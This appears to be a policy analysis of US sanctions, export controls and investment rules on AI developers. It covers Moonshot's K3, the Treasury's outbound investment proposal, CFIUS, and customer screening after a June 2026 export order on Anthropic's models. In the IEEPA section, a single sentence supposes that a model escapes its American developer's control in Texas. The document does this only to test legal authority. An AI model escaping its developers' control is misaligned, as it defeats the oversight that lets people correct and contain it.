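The threat would also give the Treasury little leverage unless it stated what it wanted. Moonshot cannot withdraw K3, but it could promise to stop distilling American models, and the American developers could partly check this from their own records. It could also pay compensation, as ZTE paid a penalty. But Bessent and Kratsios described an offence and did not say what would settle it. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that the administration's distinction between theft and open development could become a basis for action against particular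 companies. The same distinction would also work for a settlement, because it would let Moonshot go on publishing models.

### Why a US developer is harder to block

IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property being blocked. Moonshot's property meets this requirement because the company is foreign. The requirement is harder to meet for an American developer, whose accounts, buildings and model weights belong to an American company.

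Officials have overcome this obstacle before. In December 2001 OFAC froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity incorporated in Illinois, while investigating whether it funded terrorism. The charity argued that the money belonged to an American corporation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that what mattered was who stood to benefit from the property, and that the charity held its funds for the benefit of people abroad.

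A frontier developer does not hold its assets in trust for foreigners. Foreign investors may own some of its shares, but a shareholder does not ordinarily own part of the company's computers or weights. The government would have a stronger claim over the shares themselves, or over money that foreign customers had paid in advance. It could argue that the phrase "any interest" in IEEPA includes an investor's indirect interest in everything the company owns. That reading would bring nearly every large American company under the statute, and a court would have good reason to doubt that Congress intended it.

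IEEPA's other main condition is a threat from abroad. The theft of a model's weights by Chinese hackers would meet it, but a model that escaped its American developer's control in Texas would fit it poorly. Officials could not use the two existing grounds in the Texas case either, because PAIPA applies only to foreign persons, as the cyber order has since President Trump amended it in June 2025. The president would need to declare a new emergency or find an existing one that fits.

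OFAC does have one advantage over BIS, which is that it doesn't have to show that anything has left the country. The Harvard Law Review points out that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. Officials could therefore use sanctions law to stop a blocked foreign company from using an American model remotely, without having to settle whether a prompt is an export. But sanctions law would not have supported an order as broad as the one in June.

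The Supreme Court's February 2026 tariff ruling, *Learning Resources*, makes courts less likely to uphold ambitious uses of IEEPA. The Court declined, by six votes to three, to read a power to impose tariffs into the word "regulate". Ordinary blocking is safe, because the statute expressly lets the president block and prohibit transactions. But IEEPA also lets the president "direct and compel" dealings in foreign-owned property, and a future administration might read those words as permission to order safety tests or to charge developers for access to foreign markets. A charge would closely resemble a tariff. The ruling would apply less directly to an order to carry out tests, since the majority relied on Congress's control over taxes, but the Court's reluctance to find a large new power in a general verb would still count against it.

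### Information, and software that nobody owns

In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using these powers to control trade in "informational materials". The provision, known as the Berman Amendment, now covers publications, films, CD-ROMs and similar items "regardless of format or medium of transmission". An American may therefore import a book from an embargoed country, and the president may not restrict such imports "directly or indirectly". IEEPA separately protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS's main statute has no matching limit.

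Courts relied on the amendment in 2020 to block President Trump's ban on TikTok. In August Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat, and in September the Commerce Department issued rules that would have removed TikTok from American app stores. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington suspended the ban on downloads hours before it was due to take effect. The government argued that it was only regulating business between companies, but Nichols found that the ban would indirectly restrict the videos, photographs and messages that users exchanged, and so probably exceeded the president's authority. A Pennsylvania judge reached a similar conclusion in October in a case brought by people who made videos for the app. The WeChat ban also failed in court, but that ruling rested mainly on the First Amendment.

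No court has decided whether K3 counts as informational material. Its weights are a finished file that anyone can copy, much like the contents of a CD-ROM, and an American who downloads them is importing something that already exists, without paying for it. But nobody reads weights, and the judges in the TikTok cases were protecting what people said to one another. A court might instead regard K3 as a machine in the form of a file.

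The exemption would protect a paid subscription to Moonshot's Kimi less than a free download of the same model. OFAC's regulations limit it to materials that were fully created and in existence at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the customer asks. The exemption would probably limit sanctions under PAIPA too, since PAIPA's freeze operates through IEEPA. The customer that sued over the June order also made the informational materials argument for Fable 5, in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*.

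*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) suggests another defence for people who run downloaded copies. OFAC had blocked Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from, because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. Much of the service consisted of automatic programs on the Ethereum network that nobody could alter, remove or stop others from using. A federal appeals court held that these programs were not property, because nobody could own them, so OFAC had no power to block them. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list in March 2025.

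A copy of K3 on an American server resembles those programs in that Moonshot cannot change it or take it back. But whoever runs the server can delete it, and Moonshot may still have rights in it. A developer that publishes weights under a licence claims the right to set terms for their use, and that claim could be the "interest" that OFAC needs. The claim is uncertain, because copyright protects human authorship and a computer calculates the weights. A developer that gave up all its rights on publication would make its model more like Tornado Cash and its users safer from sanctions aimed at the developer.

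The ruling binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so judges elsewhere could read "property" more broadly. The court acknowledged that criminals could use the technology it had placed outside IEEPA's reach, but said it was up to Congress to update the 1977 statute.

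## Outbound investment rules

Blocking Moonshot would cut the company off from American customers, banks and investors. The outbound investment rule deals only with investors. It bars Americans from investing in some Chinese technology companies and makes them tell the Treasury about investments in others. The Treasury does not have to name a company or accuse it of anything. Investors must work out for themselves whether the rule covers a deal, and they can be fined if they get it wrong. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much broader replacement that would bar investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system.

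### How the current rule works

The rule concerns both money and the non-financial help that comes with it. The October proposal, U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), notes that the 2023 executive order behind the programme also addressed the "intangible benefits that often accompany U.S. investments". For example, a well-known Californian fund can help a start-up recruit engineers, find customers and attract other investors.

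Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* sets out the definition of a US person, which matches the one for blocking sanctions. A US person must also notify the Treasury of certain deals by a foreign company it controls, and take all reasonable steps to stop that company from making banned deals. An American partner at a Singapore fund may not knowingly direct a deal that would be illegal for an American fund.

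The target must be a "covered foreign person". This is usually a company that works on one of the listed technologies and is either based or organised in China, Hong Kong or Macau, or at least half owned by people or companies from there. A parent company elsewhere can also qualify if it gets more than half of its revenue or profit from such businesses, or spends more than half of its budget on them. The rule covers purchases of shares, loans that can convert into shares, joint ventures and new operations in China, but not ordinary bank loans.

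Under the U.S. Treasury's final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), an investor's duty when investing in an AI company depends on what the company's system is for and how much computation went into training it.

| AI system the company develops | Duty of a US investor |
|---|---|
| Intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | May not invest |
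| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | May not invest |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | May not invest |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | Must notify |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations | Must notify |
| Anything else | None |

Thirty H100 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed would pass 10^23 operations in a little over three months, and 3,000 would pass 10^25 in the same time. The lower threshold therefore covers many small start-ups, while the upper one was meant for companies near the frontier.

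The Entity List, a government blacklist, does not itself restrict investment, but the outbound rule bans an otherwise notifiable deal if the target is on that list. An American fund that wanted to buy new shares privately from Zhipu after January 2025 would have had to check both the rule and the list.

An investor who must notify the Treasury of a deal does not need its permission to complete it. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes notification as a post-closing requirement, and the investor has 30 days after completing the deal to file. The Treasury can use the notice to decide what to ban later, but the start-up will already have the money.

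### The COINS Act and the October proposal

The COINS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, kept most of this design. Covington (2025) found that nearly all the changes to definitions in earlier drafts of the bill brought them into line with the Treasury's rule. The programme will now expire after seven years unless Congress renews it, according to *COINS Act* (2026). O'Melveny notes that the act also lets the Treasury publish a partial list of covered companies and give investors confidential, non-binding advice on a planned deal. That would spare small funds some of the work of finding out whether a deal is covered.

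Congress let the Treasury set the technical limits, and the Treasury's proposal goes well beyond the old rule. It makes four main changes for investors in AI.

Treasury's proposed rule adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries covered, but not Venezuela, which the act named conditionally, according to Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

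The proposal also covers more technologies. The act required the Treasury to add supercomputing and hypersonic systems (missiles and aircraft that travel at more than five times the speed of sound). *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026) explains that the act also let the Treasury Secretary add others after consulting Congress and taking public comments, and that the Secretary chose biotechnology. In semiconductors, the proposal would ban investment in Chinese makers of high-bandwidth memory, the part that currently limits Huawei's output of AI chips.

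The proposed rule drops the thresholds for AI. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) reports that the ban would apply to any covered foreign person that develops a "super intelligence system". The Trump administration uses this term for AI in general, not only for especially intelligent systems. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) reads the definition as including anything that runs on a model, such as agent software, industrial robots, driverless cars and drones.

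Finally, it widens the class of covered companies. A company registered anywhere would count as Chinese if a Chinese citizen, company or government body could direct its management, by contract or otherwise. Its main place of business would be where it did most of its work, even if its formal headquarters were elsewhere. As Rhodium Group describes the change, a London start-up with a Chinese chief executive could fall under the ban even with no staff in China.

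Some deals would become easier. The rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases, according to ABC News. O'Melveny says the act would also exempt underwriting a company's initial public offering, which the current rule covers.

The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026. The new rule would not apply to deals that investors have already completed.

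### One fund, one start-up and a Hong Kong listing

Suppose a San Francisco fund wants to pay $5 million for 8 percent of a start-up in Hangzhou. Two years later, the start-up lists in Hong Kong and the fund buys more of its shares on the exchange. The start-up has no military customers and is not on any blacklist.

| What the fund does | Current rule | October proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Buys 8 percent; the start-up's largest model took 10^22 operations and translates menus | No duty | Barred |
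| Buys 8 percent; the largest model took 3 × 10^24 operations | Allowed; must notify within 30 days | Barred |
| Buys 8 percent; the largest model took 2 × 10^25 operations | Barred | Barred |
| Pays $40,000 for a tiny stake instead | Same as above for each model | Outside the rule |
| Buys ordinary shares on the Hong Kong exchange after the listing | Allowed | Allowed |

Under the current rule, the fund's lawyers would spend most of their time on the first three rows. They would have to ask the start-up how much computation it had used and decide whether to believe the answer. The proposal would spare them that work because it would prohibit the investment regardless of the amount.

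In the last row, the fund may buy $50 million of the start-up's shares once they are publicly traded, even though it may not give the company $5 million while it is private. The exception applies only if the fund gets no more than the rights of an ordinary small shareholder, so negotiating a board seat would rule it out. The distinction makes sense if the Treasury's main worry is the advice and contacts that investors provide, since someone who buys shares on an exchange provides neither. The money also goes to the seller, not the company, unless the company is issuing new shares.

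But exempting listed shares still lets American investors help a developer raise capital. Strong American demand raises a listed developer's share price, so it can raise more money for chips when it next issues shares. Zhipu has been listed since January 2026, so Americans can buy its shares unless the Treasury adds it to the separate list of companies whose securities they may not trade. The rule therefore most affects start-ups that are too young to list.

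### A small fine and the Manus inquiry

The Treasury has announced one penalty under the programme, a $200,000 fine on Amidi, the parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), the Treasury fined Amidi because a Chinese fund it controls had put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai robotics company, in April 2025 and nobody had filed a notice. The Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 and made it public on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026).

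Amidi had failed to report an investment it was allowed to make. The fine was more than twice the sum invested, though only about half the maximum. Officials found the deal through regular market monitoring, according to 方 (2026), *美財政部對外投資安全計畫首開罰 業者對中敏感技術投資面臨高額監管* ("US Treasury's outbound investment programme issues its first fine"). If they can spot a stake of that size on their own, larger funds cannot count on going unnoticed. Under the October proposal, the same purchase would be illegal, because Noematrix makes AI for robots and the price was above $50,000.

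The more revealing case, which produced no penalty, involved Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that had become famous for an AI agent able to carry out long tasks on a computer. The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus in 2025, and the Treasury began asking questions that spring. Manus had built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Benchmark could argue that Manus had not trained anything near the thresholds. Manus also moved to Singapore. Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move, and thinks the wider definition of a Chinese company is probably meant to prevent a similar case.

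The proposal would greatly weaken both of Benchmark's possible defences. An agent would count as an AI system regardless of who trained its underlying model, and a company with Chinese managers would count as Chinese wherever it is registered. But the change would also penalise founders who really want to leave China. A Chinese engineer who moves a company to Singapore, stores its data there and follows American export law would gain no access to American capital, and so might have little reason to move.

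### Whether American money still matters to Chinese AI

American investors were once important to China's AI industry. *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (Weinstein and Luong, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found 401 deals with American participants between 2015 and 2021. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of all investment in Chinese AI companies over that period. The Americans contributed only part of that sum because investors from other countries joined the same deals. Public records seldom show how much each investor paid.

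Much of the retreat came before the rule. In June 2023, two months before President Biden signed the executive order, Sequoia Capital announced that it would split off its Chinese business. GGV Capital announced a similar split that September. Investors could see the order coming, so it may have influenced them, but they also faced a slowing Chinese economy, Beijing's crackdown on its own internet companies, and fewer chances to list Chinese start-ups in New York. Nobody can separate the rule's effect from the effects of these other pressures using the available figures.

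In the 21 months since January 2025, the Treasury has received about 100 notices, which cover semiconductors as well as AI. The notices show that some Americans still invest in Chinese technology, but they are weak evidence of what the rule prevented, since a fund that drops a banned deal has nothing to report. In *US Treasury's 'Reverse CFIUS' Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026), Skadden did not expect the COINS Act to have a major effect on investment flows, but it made that forecast in January, nine months before the Treasury proposed to ban AI investments outright.

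Chinese developers also have other sources of money. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and used no outside venture capital to build the models that made it famous. Two months after BIS blacklisted Zhipu, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into the company. The House committees found that state money also helps cover the leading developers' losses.

Capital is therefore a much weaker point of control than chips, because money from a city government in Zhejiang buys the same servers as money from American investors, while an Ascend processor cannot match an Nvidia B300. City funds do have drawbacks, since they often want factories and jobs in return and cannot introduce a founder to customers in Europe. Those drawbacks probably hurt an unknown start-up with a risky idea more than a developer that Beijing already regards as a national asset. Losing American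 investors is therefore likely to have the least effect on the strongest Chinese developers, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

Congressional Research Service (2024) records an older objection to outbound investment rules, that sanctions and export controls can already deal with the risks. The usual answer is that "capital can accelerate military-relevant capabilities just as surely as technology transfer can", as Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, put it in an Associated Press story republished by ABC News. That is true when a company would otherwise run short of capital, but for Chinese frontier developers in 2026 the shortage of computing power is more pressing.

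### What dropping the thresholds does

According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury gave up on training computation as a criterion because AI is advancing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. DeepSeek's own figures support this. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the upper threshold. DeepSeek then needed comparatively little further training to turn V3 into R1, the reasoning model that shook American stock markets in January 2025. If computation had been the only test, an American fund could have bought a stake in DeepSeek just by notifying the Treasury.

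Distillation makes the measure even less reliable because it lets a developer get more capability from each operation. Investors also have no good way to audit a start-up's training records.

Still, the thresholds gave the rule some connection to danger. More computation generally produces a more capable model, and a company with 3,000 advanced chips is more likely than one with thirty to build a model that can plan a cyber attack. The lower threshold for models trained on biological data matched the danger more closely, because a model trained on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen even if it can't hold a conversation. The October proposal would treat the maker of a menu translator the same as the maker of a model that can attack a power grid.

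Because the ban would no longer depend on what a company builds, no company could escape it by building something safer. The ban would also stop Americans from funding Chinese start-ups whose product reduces risk, such as a monitor that detects misbehaving AI agents, if the monitor itself runs on a model. The Treasury would lose information too. Officials have learned from the notices it receives which Chinese companies are training mid-sized models and who is backing them, but few deals will be left to report if the law bars every such deal above $50,000.

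Lowering the upper threshold to 10^24 would have covered V3 and left most robot makers under the duty to notify. The Treasury would have had to revise the number every year or two, and a start-up could have falsely claimed to be just below it. But investors would still have had a reason to ask how powerful a company's models were.

The proposed ban on biotechnology investment is similarly mixed. One part covers companies that engineer living things to produce restricted toxins, or new agents that can cause disease or death. This part addresses catastrophic risk about as directly as an investment rule can. Other parts cover biofuels, vaccines and antibody treatments, according to WilmerHale. Vaccines are among the main defences against an engineered pandemic, so cutting off investment in their makers could make such a pandemic worse.

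### Money going into American developers

The outbound rule does not restrict investment in US developers. An American pension fund may invest any amount in a San Francisco company, regardless of how dangerous the company's next model may be or how little it spends on safety. The rule affects such a company only when the company itself invests. Under the COINS Act (text published by CounselStack), acquiring or leasing property in a country of concern is a covered transaction if the investor knows this will create a covered company. An American developer that opened a model-training laboratory in Shanghai could therefore break the law.

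CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American developers and can unwind deals, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Penalties and Stronger Enforcement Authorities on Foreign Investment in U.S.* Since 2018 it has also covered some minority stakes. It can review a stake in a company that works with critical technology or holds sensitive personal data if the foreign investor gets a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions. The definition of critical technology depends heavily on export control lists, and BIS enforces no list entry for model weights. A chatbot company may have to qualify through personal data instead, because millions of users have typed medical and financial details into its chatbot.

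MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI. In a deal of this kind, CFIUS could bar the investor from accessing the model weights, restrict certain buildings to approved staff, or require an outside auditor to check both conditions. A developer that wants to close a funding round quickly has good reason to agree. These conditions help protect the weights from theft, which concerns both people worried about catastrophe and people worried about China.

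Troutman Pepper Locke points out that registering a company in Delaware does not avoid the review, because CFIUS treats an American company under foreign control as foreign. Completing the deal does not avoid it either. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to sell an American business it had already bought. When Suirui missed a deadline in the sale process, the government went to court to enforce the order, according to National Law Review.

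CFIUS has no similar power over a developer's own conduct. The president can block a deal only if there is credible evidence that the foreign investor might do something that threatens national security. If a new model can help a novice grow a pathogen, that danger exists whether or not Abu Dhabi owns 3 percent of the developer, so the committee could hardly require the company to test the model as a condition of selling the stake. CFIUS never reviews a developer that raises all its money from Americans, and it usually does not review one whose foreign investors hold ordinary shares with no special rights or access.

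## Foreign customers and their governments

Most foreigners who deal with an American AI developer are customers rather than investors. Customers outside the United States provided about a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) ("Anthropic's IPO filing shows about a third of 2025 revenue came from outside the US"). When the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to block foreigners from using two models, the company could not tell which of its users were foreign. European governments that wanted access restored had to ask the US government.

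### Finding out who a user is

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, points out that a chatbot's sign-up form does not ask for nationality. Anyone can also hide their location with a commercial VPN, which routes traffic through another country.

Complying with the June letter required checking both nationality and location, because it covered every destination abroad and every foreign person anywhere. Checking only location would have let in an Indian student in Chicago, whom the letter barred. Checking only passports would have let in an American in Paris, even though the letter covered exports to France, and turned away an Indian engineer in Seattle with a green card, whom export law does not treat as foreign.

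| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Rough location | Disguised locations; nationality |
| Payment card | Country of the issuing bank | Borrowed or stolen cards; people living abroad |
| Identity document | Citizenship | Permanent residence; who uses the account afterwards |
| Company records | Direct owners | Hidden owners; control without a majority stake |

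When a customer is a business, the developer has to trace who owns it. A software firm in Singapore may belong to a holding company in Hong Kong, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen. The Singapore firm's records show only the holding company, so the developer also has to find out who owns the holding company.

Developers also sell through resellers. Amazon, Google and other distribution partners accounted for about 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, Eastmoney reports. The cloud company, rather than the developer, may hold the customer's details, and the customer may be a software firm whose own users type the prompts. The developer can require each business in the chain to check the next, but it then relies on checks it did not carry out.

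Screening also fails when a middleman opens accounts for people the developer has barred. Each account may look ordinary, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them. Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese developers involved thousands of accounts. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that third parties had got round its controls and that it had voluntarily disclosed cases of non-compliance. Even perfect checks at sign-up would not stop an American customer from sending a model's answer to a friend abroad.

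The June order has pushed developers towards asking users more about their nationality. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their business customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A company that collects copies of millions of people's passports also has to protect those copies from theft.

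### What developers restrict on their own

Anthropic had begun screening customers by ownership nine months before the order. It already refused to serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), but Chinese companies kept using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever the organisation operates.

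Anthropic gave two reasons for barring Chinese-owned companies. Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary could distil Claude to help its parent compete. The second reason is partly commercial, but the bar also cost Anthropic revenue. A company executive put the loss in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), when Anthropic's annual sales were running at about $5 billion. Semafor called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, but that is true only of limits based on ownership.

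OpenAI limits access by location. Its list of supported countries leaves out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and in July 2024 the company began blocking programmers who connected from unsupported locations. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, said at the time that eligible business customers in China could still use them through its Azure cloud. A Chinese company that OpenAI turned away might therefore have bought the same model from Microsoft.

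BIS tried to apply an ownership test to the Entity List in the same month that Anthropic introduced its ban, but suspended the test after China retaliated. A developer can keep its ban through a trade truce because the ban doesn't need any government's agreement. But the developer can also drop it at any time, and its rivals don't have to adopt it.

In January 2024 BIS published a draft rule that would have required US cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would have recorded each customer's name, address, means of payment and network addresses. They would also have told the Commerce Department when a foreigner used their computers to train a large AI model that could help with cyber attacks.

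The first Trump administration ordered the identity checks in January 2021, on its last full day in office, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI added the reporting duty. Biden left office without finishing the rule, and President Trump then revoked the 2023 order. After the June 2026 shutdown, the R Street Institute argued that banks' "know your customer" duties still had no legal application to an AI company. The closest requirement in force is in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, which includes a duty to investigate data-centre tenants.

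The draft would not have helped Anthropic in June, because it covered rented computers on which customers run their own software and so would not have applied to a chatbot subscription. It would have been more useful in addressing a gap that still exists. A Chinese developer can lawfully rent chips in Texas, and nobody has to report what it trains on them.

### Refusing more business than the law requires

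Over-compliance means turning away lawful business to avoid the risk of a penalty, and it often makes sense for the firm. A bank may earn a few thousand dollars from a small importer, while one mistake about who owns or controls the importer could cost it millions. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling dollar payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

The best-known evidence comes from Iran. After the nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, the United States lifted many of its sanctions on foreign companies that did business there, but large European banks still stayed away. US Secretary of State John Kerry met bankers in London that May to tell them which business was lawful. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer and a former head of the Treasury's sanctions work, replied in the Wall Street Journal that the bank had no intention of doing new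 business involving Iran.

The US sanctions reimposed on Iran in 2018 exempted food and medicine. Human Rights Watch (2019), in *Maximum Pressure*, found that banks and suppliers still refused many of these transactions and that Iranian patients had trouble getting specialised drugs. Iran's falling currency and poor management also contributed to the shortages, but the exemption clearly did not persuade enough banks to process the payments.

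Anthropic's June shutdown fits the definition because it cut off Americans whom the order did not mention. It was unusual in other ways. Banks drop customers who bring in little money, but Anthropic switched off its newest flagship product. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic kept its older models available to foreigners, whereas a bank worried about one Iranian payment might have stopped doing business in Iran altogether. It also restored access as soon as the order ended, while banks stayed out of Iran for years after Washington told them they could return.

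The reaction to the November chip rule looks more like the banks' behaviour, since suppliers and lenders reportedly pulled back from data-centre projects in Southeast Asia that BIS might still have licensed. Officials who know that companies will react this way can get a wider ban than they wrote, without ever having to justify the extra restrictions.

### How allies answered the June shutdown

Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The Commission then held talks with the White House. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). NATO lost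 access to Mythos without notice. Anthropic had been discussing access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, only days before.

Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The European AI Forum, an industry group, demanded a summit and a preference for European products, which would presumably benefit its members. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the Paris company that is the EU's main developer of large models.

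Researchers disagreed about whether Europe could avoid relying on foreign models by building its own. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chips. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match Mythos or Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Röttger seems right that Europe cannot match such models in the next few years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen told the same forum that Mistral had "fallen far behind" and that Europe lacked the data centres and power generation a new competitor would need. AI Frontiers similarly notes that Meta's planned investment for 2026, $125 billion, exceeds Germany's defence budget, yet Meta has still not caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

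Many of the plans predated the order. Szczepanski (2026) notes in *Fable 5* that the Commission had presented a package on technological sovereignty just days earlier, and that Europe has no shortage of strategies. By mid-June the EU had scaled down its plans for large AI computing centres and repeatedly delayed its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The shutdown made such projects easier to defend politically, but whether governments fund them will be a better test of its effect.

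### Did customers leave?

Analysts expected foreign buyers to look for alternatives to American models. RANE forecast that limits on those models could let Chinese rivals win the competition for foreign sales. The R Street Institute called the order an effective advertisement for home-grown AI.

Usage figures show a shift to Chinese models, but it began long before the order. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of AI systems, publishes how many tokens each one processes. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that Chinese developers' share of tokens among the leading suppliers rose from 15 to 52 percent in the year to April. In mid-July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios attributes the shift to cheaper models that buyers can adapt, and neither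 advantage depended on Washington's actions in June.

Token counts also make Chinese developers' share of spending look larger than it is. Anthropic processes about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but receives roughly half of what users spend there, according to Fortune (2026). Its tokens therefore bring in about seven times as much on average as other developers' tokens. OpenRouter also covers only part of the market, since large companies often buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider.

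Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The quarter began on the day Fable 5 returned, so if many customers had left in anger, the loss should have shown up in that figure. Growth did slow, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, unpopular releases, Fable's rules on keeping users' data and possibly a seasonal dip.

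Anthropic warned investors that it could lose revenue and customer relationships because of government actions, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports. Companies list almost every possible risk in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that customers had already left. Total revenue could also keep rising despite a loss of foreign customers if American sales grew enough. A foreign share of revenue well below a third in Anthropic's 2026 accounts would be better evidence of such a loss, though it could also mean that American sales had grown faster.

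### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) set out a theory for this kind of dispute before anyone sold access to a frontier model. It argues that global networks tend to become lopsided. For example, a bank joins the messaging system that other banks already use, which makes the system more attractive to the next bank. Business ends up flowing through a few hubs, many of them in the United States.

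A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require suitable domestic laws and agencies. The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. On the internet, the United States could watch on a vast scale but had no legal mechanism for ordering companies to cut other states off. The Commerce Department tried to create that mechanism for AI models with the June letter.

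The theory also predicts that states will stay with a hub only while the benefits exceed the costs, so each use of the hub's power gives them a reason to leave. Farrell and Newman cite China's push for domestic chips after the ZTE ban as an example. They think the hub would be damaged faster if allies left than if rivals did, because allies depend more on the shared networks and are better placed to build alternatives. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, sums up the power as a bargaining advantage that comes from an actor's position in a network.

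A frontier model is a poor example of such a hub. SWIFT is valuable to a Dutch bank because Japanese banks use it too, but Claude is just as useful to a Dutch lawyer if nobody in Japan subscribes. A customer can switch models without persuading anyone else to switch. Farrell and Newman accept that the theory fails in markets with no single point of control, such as oil. The market for ordinary AI work is becoming like that. AI Frontiers judged in June that losing Fable 5 would do Europe little short-term harm, because GPT-5.5 was comparable and open models were only months behind.

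American officials control only the lead that the best American models have over free ones. That lead matters a great deal to an agency hunting for software flaws before attackers find them, but very little to a firm translating invoices. It is also temporary, since an open model may offer the same ability within a year. If the chip rules slow Chinese developers, the lead will last longer and threats to withdraw American models will be more effective. The threats would have worked better still if one company had held the lead alone, but a foreign customer cut off from Anthropic in June could go to OpenAI. An order covering every American developer would leave that customer with a weaker model.

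The prediction that others will leave has been only partly right. Europeans have a reason to leave but no frontier model of their own to switch to, and their earlier attempt to avoid American financial power is a discouraging precedent. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up a company, Instex, to handle trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction before closing in 2023.

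Chinese open-weight models offer an easier way to avoid American restrictions than Instex did, because they already work and a downloaded copy would keep running despite an export order. Customers still depend on Chinese developers for new versions, however, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing their weights. A sensible European bank might therefore buy the best American model for difficult work and keep a Chinese or French one as a backup. The bank would still count as an Anthropic customer, so sales figures would not show how much less another export order could hurt it.

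Allies also have leverage of their own. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, memory and manufacturing that American developers cannot do without, and AI Frontiers suggests that these countries could use that dependence to bargain for access to models. China used rare earths as leverage in a similar way in 2025. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and a Dutch threat to withhold chipmaking machines would hurt Dutch industry first.

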